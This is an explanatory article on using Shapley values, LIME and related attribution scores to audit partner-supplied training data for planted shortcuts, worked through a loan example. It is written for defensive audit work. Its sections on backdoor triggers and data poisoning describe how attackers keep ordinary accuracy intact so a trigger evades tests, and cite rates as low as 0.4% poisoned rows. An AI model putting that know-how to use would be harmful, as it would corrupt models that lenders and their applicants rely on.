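# Feature attribution for auditing training data: Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance

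## What the audit asks and what an attribution score is

Feature attribution techniques score each input of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to the model's output. People often use these scores to explain a single decision, such as why a model rejected a loan applicant, but they can also use them to check training data. Before accepting new data, an auditor trains one model without it and another with it, scores the inputs of both, and looks for an input that matters far more in the second model than it should. Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance are three ways of computing the scores.

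Such checks matter because many organisations train models on data that somebody else collected. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with the US National Security Agency and other agencies, warned that third-party data may contain inaccurate material, whether by accident or malice. A model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the logic. The agencies advise organisations to verify a dataset before using it and to revalidate the model whenever they add new data.

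### How a model learns, and how it can pass its test anyway

In supervised learning, a training algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts a model to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels (NIST, 2025). Nobody writes down the rule the model should follow, and any rule that predicts the labels well will lower the loss, including unintended ones.

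A lender has a trusted table of its own past loans, and a partner offers it 20,000 more records. Each row in either table is one loan, with the borrower's income and existing debt, a referral code of 0 or 1, and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". Income and debt affect repayment. The referral code is an administrative leftover with no bearing on it, and in the lender's own records 0s and 1s are spread randomly across repaid and defaulted loans. In the partner's file, however, someone has tied the code to the label, so that nearly every repaid loan has a 1 and nearly every default has a 0. A model trained on these rows can lower its loss by using the code, and it will then favour any future applicant whose code is 1.

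The usual safeguard is a test set, a random portion of the rows that developers keep out of training and use to measure accuracy. Accuracy on these rows shows whether a model has merely memorised its training rows, but not whether it relies on the referral code, because the test rows come from the same file and have the same link between code and label. Suppose the code matches the label in 95% of the partner's rows, while the best rule using income and debt is right 80% of the time. On test rows from the partner's file, the code looks more accurate by 15 percentage points. On the lender's own applicants, where the code is random, it is right only half the time.

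Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this by training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures of the same kind very well. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have passed the original test, since the moons were smaller than the stars, so no test on pictures from the same source could show whether the network was using shape, location or pixel count.

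The best-known real case comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled images from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Their model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the test images from the two original systems. A network could also tell which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

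These figures make it plausible that the model was using the hospital as a stand-in for the disease, but hospitals differ in many ways, and the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With equal rates, the model performed about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. With a roughly tenfold difference in rates, its score on the pooled test rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The partner's file would have a similar effect on the lender, raising the test result while making the data worse.

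Later medical work found similar failures. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, and a dataset from a single region had the same problem. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a case in which scanner identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points to two reasons why training might settle on the wrong input when a good one is available. Training tends to favour patterns that are easier to learn and patterns with less noise. The referral code is easier to learn than income because it is a single clean digit, and it is less noisy because plenty of people with good incomes default.

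It is worth testing the lender's new model on only the lender's own rows, where a drop in accuracy would be a warning. But the partner's customers may differ from the lender's for legitimate reasons, and the drop would not show which column caused it. Attribution scores are meant to identify that column.

### Two models and the data behind them

The lender's existing records are the trusted data, which have already been accepted for training. The partner's 20,000 records are the candidate data, which have been proposed for training. The auditor trains a baseline model on the trusted data alone and a candidate model on both sets, with the same algorithm and settings. "Trusted" only means accepted, so the lender's records could also have faults. If they had the same fault as the partner's, both models would learn it and comparing them might not reveal it.

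Researchers who study attacks on training data use much the same setup. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) trained a clean baseline for each combination of dataset and model, then retrained the model on every corrupted version of the data. The experimenters left the test set unchanged and fixed the random seed, which controls chance in training. An auditor has a harder job than these experimenters, who knew how they had corrupted the data. The auditor also has to allow for retraining variation, the differences in scores between models trained on the same data with different seeds.

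### What the score measures

A feature is one input to the model, such as a column in a loan table, a region of an image or a word in a text. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines feature attribution as quantifying how the features of an input influence the model's output, with one score per feature. The simplest way to get a score is to remove or change a feature and measure how much the output changes. For example, an early method for images covers part of a picture with a grey square and records the change in the prediction.

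Removing a feature from a table is harder, because most models need a number in every column. The auditor therefore needs background data, which are examples that supply replacement values for the removed feature. Suppose the candidate model gives an applicant with referral code 1 a 0.85 probability of repaying. The auditor replaces the code with those of a few hundred background loans, one at a time, keeping income and debt fixed, and the average prediction is 0.60. The difference, 0.25, is a crude attribution score for the code. This score depends on the background data. If every background loan also had code 1, the replacement would change nothing and the score would be zero, even if the model relied heavily on the code.

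Changing one feature at a time also misses effects that features have only in combination, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If a model approves applicants when either their income is high or the code is 1, then for an applicant who meets both conditions, removing either feature alone doesn't change the decision. Shapley values address this by considering features in groups as well as singly.

The 0.25 above is a local score, which applies to one prediction. A global score sums or averages over many predictions. The referral code pushes predictions up for applicants with a 1 and down for applicants with a 0, so its local scores could cancel to near zero in a plain average. Averaging their absolute values avoids this.

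To compare two models, the auditor also computes both models' scores on the same set of examples, called the reference rows. If the rows differed, a difference in scores might come from the applicants and not from the models. The reference rows are the loans whose predictions the auditor wants to explain, while the background data only supplies the substitute values.

The three methods put different questions to the model:

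- Shapley values: how much does each feature add to this prediction, on average over all the orders in which one could add the features?
- LIME: which features carry the most weight in a simple model fitted to the complex model's outputs for cases near this one?
- Permutation importance: how much does the model's error rise when one shuffles a feature's values across the examples?

Shapley values and LIME start from single predictions. Permutation importance is calculated over a whole dataset, and it needs the true labels because it measures error.

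### Shortcuts and triggers

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task as intended. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Relevance is therefore a human judgement. The survey's example is a model that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Relying on water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird, but legitimate if the task is to recognise the habitat. An auditor has to decide which columns are legitimate before judging whether the scores reveal a problem.

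An accidental shortcut is one that nobody intended. It can reflect the world, as with waterbirds, which spend more time on water, or it can come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. The partner might have issued referral code 1 only at a branch in a prosperous town, which would have tied the code to repayment without any bad faith.

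A planted shortcut is a feature that someone has deliberately tied to a label across many rows. The referral code in the running example is one. The motive is not always hostile, since researchers plant shortcuts in datasets to test their methods. A model would learn the same rule from the same 20,000 rows whether a saboteur or a careless clerk had filled in the column. Attribution scores can therefore show that the candidate model relies on the code, but not why the code was there.

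A backdoor trigger is a rare planted pattern that changes the model's output only when it is present. In the standard example, BadNets (2017), the attackers add a small patch to some training images and change their labels to a class of the attackers' choice. The trained model then assigns any image with the patch to that class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) formally states the attacker's two aims, which are that the model should respond to the trigger and that its performance on ordinary inputs should barely change. Achieving the second aim defeats the accuracy test. NIST notes that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard metrics, whereas a backdoor affects only a small set of inputs.

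Tabular data is vulnerable too. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) attacked models trained on four datasets, one of them made up of loans. Altering a single column was enough for the trigger to work almost every time, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. In another version, they set three columns to their most common values, a combination that no clean row contained. When they used each column's lowest value instead, poisoning 0.4% of the training rows (80 rows in a file of 20,000) was enough for the trigger to work in nearly every case.

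*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from insurance, argues that an attacker could succeed by altering records from just one branch or broker. It also observes that the values in a table have to look realistic, which makes a trigger hard to distinguish from an ordinary feature value.

Khaddaj and colleagues treat a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, and its support as the set of training examples that have the property. On this definition a trigger is one more feature, and a planted shortcut differs from it mainly in having far more support. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large image collection without changing the labels, and found that a hat then pushed the model's predictions for other pictures towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball worked as a trigger in the original, unaltered collection. They conclude that no method can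 tell planted features from natural ones without some assumption about the data or the attack, which means an audit always needs someone who knows what the columns mean.

### Scoring features and scoring rows

Feature attribution identifies the inputs that matter to a trained model. Finding the training examples that made them matter requires data attribution, which scores each training row. The most direct version, as Zhang and colleagues explain, is leave-one-out, which removes one row, retrains the model, and records how its performance changes. Doing this for every row in the partner's file would take 20,000 retrainings, and much of the research on data attribution looks for approximations that need less computation.

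The two kinds of score are useful for different decisions. A high feature score for the referral code gives the lender a reason to hold the file back or drop the column. To keep the legitimate part of the file, the lender has to find the rows from which the model learned to use the code, and the feature score does not identify them.

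## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among its inputs

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. This is hard because people may earn more together than separately, so what each could earn alone does not determine what each should get. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in the early 1950s. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as an estimate of their "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A coalition is any subset of the players, and a player's marginal worth is how much the coalition's earnings change when that player joins.

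To explain a prediction, the method treats the features as the players and the prediction as the earnings. Each feature's score is the average change in the prediction when its value is added to the model's inputs, over all the orders in which the features could be added.

### The formula, worked by hand

Let S be a set of features, and let v(S) be the model's average prediction when it has an applicant's true values for the features in S and background data supplies the rest. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

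φ_i = Σ_S |S|!(n−|S|−1)!/n! · [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when i joins S. The fraction is the share of all n! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those members can be ordered in |S|! ways and the features after i in (n−|S|−1)! ways.

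Take one loan applicant with a good income (I), some existing debt (D) and referral code 1 (R). The candidate model gives this applicant a 0.81 probability of repaying, compared with an average of 0.50 over the background loans. With three features there are eight coalitions:

| Known features | none | I | D | R | I, D | I, R | D, R | I, D, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

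For the referral code, the formula gives

φ_R = 1/3 (0.70 − 0.50) + 1/6 (0.86 − 0.60) + 1/6 (0.65 − 0.45) + 1/3 (0.81 − 0.55) = 0.23

Listing the six possible orders gives the same answer and shows where it comes from:

| Order | Income | Debt | Referral code |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, R | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.26 |
| I, R, D | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.26 |
| D, I, R | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.26 |
| D, R, I | +0.16 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
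| R, I, D | +0.16 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| R, D, I | +0.16 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Average | +0.13 | −0.05 | +0.23 |

The code adds 0.20 if it comes before income and 0.26 if it comes after. The extra 0.06 arises only when the model has both values, and the averaging gives half of it to each feature.

The same averaging also works for the earlier model that approves anyone with a high income or code 1. Suppose the applicant has both and the background applicants have neither. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, but when features are added one at a time, whichever comes first raises it from 0 to 1. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so each scores 0.5.

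Now suppose the baseline model ignores the code but makes the same average predictions as the candidate model when the code is unknown. Its values are 0.50 with nothing known, 0.60 with income, 0.45 with debt and 0.55 with both, and adding the code to any of these sets does not change the value. The code therefore contributes 0 in all six orders and scores 0. Income scores +0.10 and debt scores −0.05.

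### What the properties mean for an auditor

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination: efficiency, symmetry, the dummy property and additivity, which the paper calls linearity.

Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Here 0.13 − 0.05 + 0.23 = 0.31, which is the prediction of 0.81 minus the average of 0.50. The code accounts for 0.23 of that difference, while income and debt, the columns a loan officer would expect to matter, together account for only 0.08.

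By symmetry, two features that make the same contribution to every coalition get the same score. This can make a planted signal harder to see. If the partner's file contained the signal in ten columns and the model relied on them equally, each column would get a tenth of the credit and might look harmless. Aas and colleagues propose grouping dependent features and scoring each group, which would make the signal easier to see.

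The dummy property gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes v, which is why the code scores 0 in the baseline model. An auditor can therefore expect a score of zero for a column that the model should ignore.

Additivity means that the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. Subtracting one model's scores from another's therefore gives the scores for the difference between their predictions, provided both calculations use the same background data. The two models differ by 0.26 on this applicant (0.81 against 0.55). Subtracting the baseline scores from the candidate scores divides that 0.26 into +0.03 for income, 0 for debt and +0.23 for the code.

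*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and justified it with a slightly different list of properties. One of them, consistency, requires that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its score in the first model be at least as large too. So if the candidate data increases the code's contribution whichever other facts about an applicant the model is given, the code's score cannot fall.

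Lundberg and Lee also claimed that their list of properties singles out the Shapley value without requiring symmetry. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample using a model that multiplies three yes-or-no features. If the features are always added in the same order, the last feature gets nearly all the credit, yet the scores still have every property on Lundberg and Lee's list. The Shapley value would give each feature a third of the credit. The counterexample doesn't affect the Shapley formula, because the Shapley value does have symmetry.

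### What it means for a feature to be absent

These properties apply to any game v but do not determine how to turn a model into a game. To define v, someone has to decide what the model should output when some features are missing. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this undermines the usual case for Shapley values, because v can be defined in many ways, each giving a different "unique" answer, and these answers can differ greatly.

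One older method retrains the model on every subset of the features. The lender would have to train eight models, and the scores would describe all eight, although the lender is thinking of using only one. The two main alternatives keep the model fixed.

The marginal value function replaces the absent features with values from background data, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

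Here f is the model, x_S holds the applicant's known values, and X_rest holds the replacement values. To find v({R}), the auditor keeps the applicant's code and averages the predictions over incomes and debts copied from background loans. The auditor should copy the absent values together from one row. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are both 1 in half the rows and both 0 in the other half. The average prediction is 0.5 over whole rows, but 0.25 if each column is drawn separately.

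The conditional value function averages over the rows that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

To find v({R}) this way, the auditor averages the model's predictions for only the background loans with code 1, leaving their incomes and debts unchanged. If people with code 1 tend to have higher incomes, the average goes up even when the model doesn't use the code.

For example, suppose the model is f = x1 and the data has a second column, x2, that the model does not use. Both columns are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ.

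| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | ρ·x2 |
| x1, x2 | x1 | x1 |

The two functions differ only in the row for x2 alone, because knowing x2 lets one predict x1 as about ρ·x2. With the marginal function, x2 contributes nothing in either order and scores 0. With the conditional function, x2 contributes ρ·x2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is ρ·x2/2. The remaining x1 − ρ·x2/2 goes to x1. If ρ is 0.8 and both values are 1, x2 scores 0.4 even though the model doesn't use it, and x1 scores 0.6.

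### Which version shows that a model uses a planted column?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so in practice they assumed that the features were independent and used marginal averages as an approximation. This started a debate about whether the approximation was an error to fix or a better definition than the original.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the marginal version with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the quantities they represent affect one another in the world. To find an input's effect, one therefore sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution, as the marginal function does. The conditional function also includes what the known value implies about the other inputs. In the paper's example, the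 model reads one column and ignores an exact copy of it, with values 0 and 1 equally common. When both columns are 1, the conditional function gives each a score of 0.25, so the scores don't show which column the model reads.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model on a dataset of 442 patients to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model used only three of the ten, but the conditional scores for the other seven were not zero.

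Sundararajan and Najmi also found that the conditional version breaks down when few rows match. If each of a patient's values is unique in the data, only the patient's own row matches any known value. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. One can count nearby rows as matches, but the scores then depend on the distance cutoff. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with values from a single reference row, a method they call Baseline Shapley. Averaging its scores over many reference rows gives the marginal version.

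Aas and colleagues disagree, arguing that features in real data are rarely independent and that ignoring the dependence can give very wrong explanations. They developed several ways of estimating the conditional averages and tested them on simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, the marginal approximation did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The tests show that their methods are better at estimating conditional values, but not whether conditional values are the right ones to use.

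Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. To test the marginal version, they trained a model to predict default on a large set of peer-to-peer loans. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time, to see how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, because the conditional values had given credit to features that the model did not use, and changing those features had no effect on the prediction.

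The conditional version did better in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, which aimed to learn about the world. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across each group. Marginal scores did about as well when the researchers switched to a model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, compared with six hours to estimate the conditional averages.

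*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to the preference for being true to the model. It argues that this approach takes the model out of the setting where people use it, which makes the model's effect on real populations harder to assess. The objection is strong when an auditor asks who gains and who loses from a lending model, but weaker when the auditor asks only whether the model reads a particular column.

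To apply the f = x1 example to that narrower question, let x1 be income and x2 the referral code, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8 in the background data. Suppose a clean model uses only income, a corrupted model uses only the code, and an applicant has a value of 1 for both inputs. The code's marginal score is 0 in the clean model and 1 in the corrupted one, while its conditional scores are 0.4 and 0.6. Conditional scoring therefore makes the clean model look suspicious and the corrupted one less so, and it shrinks the gap that the auditor is looking for from 1 to 0.2.

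An auditor checking for a planted column should therefore use the marginal version. Taking the background rows from the lender's own records can also help. The code is random in those records, so it carries no information about the other columns, and even the conditional version gives it a score of zero if the model ignores it.

A drawback of the marginal version is that mixing values from different rows can produce applicants who could not exist. The model's outputs for such rows may be erratic, since nothing like them appeared in its training data. This is less of a worry for the referral code. Code 1 combined with a low income and heavy debt may be rare in the partner's file, but it will turn up regularly among the lender's own applicants, so the model's output for that combination matters.

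Conditional scores are still useful when the suspect column is not in the model. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index and found that conditional scores gave the index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. A lender that had deleted the referral code could use conditional scores to look for signs that another column, such as a branch number, was acting as a proxy for it. Chen and colleagues point out that checking the correlations directly can also reveal such proxies.

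### Computing the scores

The loan example needed eight coalitions. Each additional feature doubles the number, so 10 features need 1,024 and 20 need more than a million. Each coalition also needs an average over background rows, so with 20 features and 100 background rows, a single applicant requires about 105 million predictions. Aas and colleagues consider the exact calculation intractable beyond about ten features.

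The simplest shortcut is to sample some of the orders. The auditor picks a random order and a random background loan. Following that order, the auditor replaces the loan's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, and records how the prediction changes at each step. Averaging each feature's changes over many repetitions gives an estimate of its Shapley value. With 20 features, each repetition takes 21 predictions, so 1,000 repetitions take 21,000.

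Sampling introduces error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of repetitions, so halving it takes four times as many. In the loan example, the code contributes either 0.20 or 0.26 with equal probability, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the average of 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.003. This assumes that the auditor knows each v(S) exactly. Using one random background loan per order adds more error.

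KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the scores that make the sum

φ_0 + Σ_{i∈S} φ_i

as close as possible to v(S) across the coalitions. Here φ_0 is the average prediction. The regression minimises the squared errors, giving each coalition the weight

(n−1) / [C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n−|S|)]

where C(n,|S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the scores to add up exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression gives the Shapley values.

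We can check this with the loan example. With three features, the other six coalitions have equal weight. The scores 0.13, −0.05 and 0.23 predict 0.63 for income alone, which is 0.03 above the true value of 0.60. They are also 0.03 too high for three other coalitions (the code alone, income with debt, and debt with the code) and exactly right for the remaining two. No other way of dividing the 0.31 gives a smaller total squared error.

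KernelSHAP saves computation in larger problems because coalitions have unequal weights. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weights and fits the regression to the sample. Running the regression on all coalitions of n features would take time proportional to 2^n + n³, so the method needs sampling to be practical for large n.

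Lundberg and Lee compared the two shortcuts on a decision tree with 10 features and on another that used 3 of 100. KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of model evaluations, especially when its regression included a penalty favouring simple answers. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that sampling orders works well for small or nearly linear models, so a lender with such a model may not need anything more elaborate.

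TreeSHAP is for models made of decision trees, such as those built with XGBoost. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an applicant's features, ending at a leaf that holds a prediction. Whether an applicant reaches a given leaf depends only on the few features tested along the way. TreeSHAP can therefore work through the leaves instead of listing or sampling coalitions, which removes the sampling error. Additivity allows it to combine the results from hundreds of trees.

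The results still depend on how the software treats absent features. The original TreeSHAP did not take background data from the auditor. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg told them by email that TreeSHAP assumed the features followed "the distribution generated by the tree". In an audit, this would give the baseline and candidate models different background distributions, because they consist of different trees. Some of the difference between their scores could then come from the background rather than from how the models use the features. Aas and colleagues found that TreeSHAP could estimate the conditional values very inaccurately when features were dependent. Janzing and colleagues note that the tree explainer in the SHAP software later changed to marginal averages. An auditor should check which setting the software uses and supply the same background rows for both models.

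Researchers are still looking for estimators that need fewer evaluations. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) divides current methods into three groups: those that reuse each sampled coalition in the estimates for all the features, those that use weighted regression as KernelSHAP does, and those that combine the two. RegressionMSR, a combined method, first fits a simpler model to the sampled coalition values and computes Shapley values from that model. It then reuses the sampled coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of what the simpler model missed, and adds them as a correction. All of these methods give the exact answer if they evaluate every coalition, so their differences matter only when the auditor can evaluate just a small fraction of the coalitions.

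*ShapleyOG* (2026) chooses the coalitions as it goes. It starts with the empty and full coalitions, each feature alone, and each set that leaves out one feature. It then repeatedly fits a statistical model to the results so far and evaluates the coalition predicted to be most informative, from a pool of 10,240. Its tests cover 15 explanation problems with 13 to 111 features, including tabular, image and language models. The refitting takes time, so the method is most useful when each prediction is slow or expensive. A loan model usually returns predictions in a fraction of a second, so simpler sampling may work just as well.

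None of these estimators removes retraining variation, because a more exact estimate is still an estimate for one trained model.

### Scores for a whole model

A feature's global score is usually its mean absolute Shapley value over the reference rows. Chen and colleagues used this score to rank genes. It measures how far a feature moves the predictions on average, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

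SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) measures the effect on accuracy directly. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define a new game in which a coalition's value is the amount by which it reduces the model's loss:

v(S) = (average loss when the model knows no features) − (average loss when it knows the features in S)

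The Shapley formula then divides the total reduction in loss among the features. SAGE needs the true labels as well as the predictions because it measures loss.

The two summaries can disagree, and the disagreement is useful to an auditor. Suppose a model uses only the referral code, predicting a 0.7 chance of repayment for code 1 and 0.3 for code 0. Half the applicants have each code, and half of all applicants repay. The average prediction is 0.5, so the code's Shapley value is +0.2 for applicants with code 1 and −0.2 for those with code 0. The mean absolute value is therefore 0.2 on any set of rows with these proportions.

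The code's SAGE value depends on whether the code predicts repayment in the rows used to compute the value. Loss here is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for repaid and 0 for defaulted. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a loss of 0.25. In the partner's rows, the code matches the outcome 95% of the time, and using it reduces the loss to 0.11, so its SAGE value is +0.14. In the lender's own rows, the code matches only half the time, and using it raises the loss to 0.29, so its SAGE value is −0.04.

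If a column has a large mean absolute Shapley value and a negative SAGE value on trusted rows, the model therefore relies on that column, and its predictions are worse as a result. Covert and colleagues report that when a model performed unexpectedly badly, SAGE helped them identify which features had become corrupted.

Computing SAGE by explaining the loss on every row separately and averaging the results is slow, so Covert and colleagues sample orders and rows together. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and they suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below about 1% of the range of the scores. Their definition uses conditional averages, so a feature the model does not use can get a non-zero score, but their algorithm samples replacement values marginally. They acknowledge that this makes the scores reflect how the model works more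 than how much information each feature contains.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using global Shapley scores as a rule for choosing which columns to keep, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley properties do not lead to a good selection. If the lender drops the referral code and retrains, the new model may rely on the remaining columns in ways the old scores did not predict, so the auditor has to score the new model too.

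## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it the year before KernelSHAP, which uses the same kind of regression. The idea is that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave simply near one input, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model an auditor can query.

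### The algorithm

The first step is to choose an interpretable representation, which is a list of components that a person can understand, each of which can be present or absent. For a loan applicant, these could be income, debt and referral code. The applicant is then represented as (1, 1, 1), with every component present.

LIME next draws random strings of 0s and 1s, written z', and turns each into a model input z. A 1 keeps the applicant's value and a 0 replaces it. For instance, the string (1, 0, 1) becomes a loan with the applicant's income and code but a different debt. LIME runs the model on z to get the prediction f(z).

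Copies close to the original get more weight. The weight is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²)

where D is a measure of distance between the applicant x and the copy z, and σ is the kernel width. An identical copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has 0.02.

LIME then looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π_x(z)(f(z) − g(z'))² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how badly g reproduces the complex model's outputs, with errors on nearby copies weighted more heavily. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models for g and made the penalty infinite for any model with more than K features, which limits the length of the explanation. Finding the best K features exactly is impractical, so they selected K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the linear model on those features by least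 squares.

The coefficients of g are the scores. A coefficient of 0.2 on the referral code means that, for copies near this applicant, keeping the code raises the predicted chance of repayment by about 0.2. If the complex model is far from linear even near the applicant, no linear g will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the samples and reporting that with the scores.

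To test whether LIME's scores identify the right features, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify any product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Removing one word at a time worked much worse on the trees, because a single removal often left the prediction unchanged.

Using 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest. It took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. At those speeds, explaining 1,000 reference rows for two models would take less than two hours for random forests and about two weeks for image networks, although current hardware is faster.

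### Tables, text and images

For text, the components are usually words, and a 0 means the word is deleted or replaced with a placeholder. For images, the components are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, explains that a 0 means the patch is replaced with a reference value, such as the average brightness.

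Tables are more complicated. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the default software handles numerical columns. It divides each column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training set's rows. The component is a range, such as "income between 45 and 70", and it counts as present if the copy's income is in the same bin as the applicant's. To make a copy, the software independently picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from within it, so some copies are unlike any real applicant.

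Because the copies depend only on the bins, any two applicants in the same bins get the same scores, apart from sampling noise. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with an income above 50,000, and two adjacent quartile boundaries for income are 45,000 and 70,000. An applicant earning 48,000 and one earning 60,000 would get the same explanation if their other features also fell in the same bins, although the model rejects the first and approves the second.

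The representation also limits what LIME can detect. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro". No superpixel explains this, because the tone covers the whole picture. For the same reason, an auditor looking at superpixels could miss a faint tint planted in every picture of one class.

### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

The model that approves everyone with an income above 50 approves the applicant with 60, and LIME can also explain this decision without bins. If the weighted copies have normally distributed incomes with mean 60 and standard deviation s, the slope of the fitted line is φ(10/s)/s, where φ is the standard normal density and 10 is the distance from the applicant's income to the cutoff.

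| Standard deviation s | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope | almost 0 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.004 |

At s = 2, the cutoff is five standard deviations away, so the model approves nearly every copy and income seems not to matter. The slope is steepest at s = 10 and flattens again as the neighbourhood becomes very wide. The model is the same each time, so an auditor who used different widths for the baseline and candidate models could find a difference that did not exist.

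A narrow neighbourhood can also hide a planted feature. The earlier model approves applicants with either a high income or referral code 1, and suppose an applicant has both. If LIME samples the four combinations of present and absent equally often, and the squared distance is the number of components removed, then with a very wide kernel income and the code each score 0.5, the same as their Shapley values. Each score falls to 0.27 with σ = 1 and to 0.02 with σ = 0.5. The narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to copies with at most one component removed, and removing one never changes the decision.

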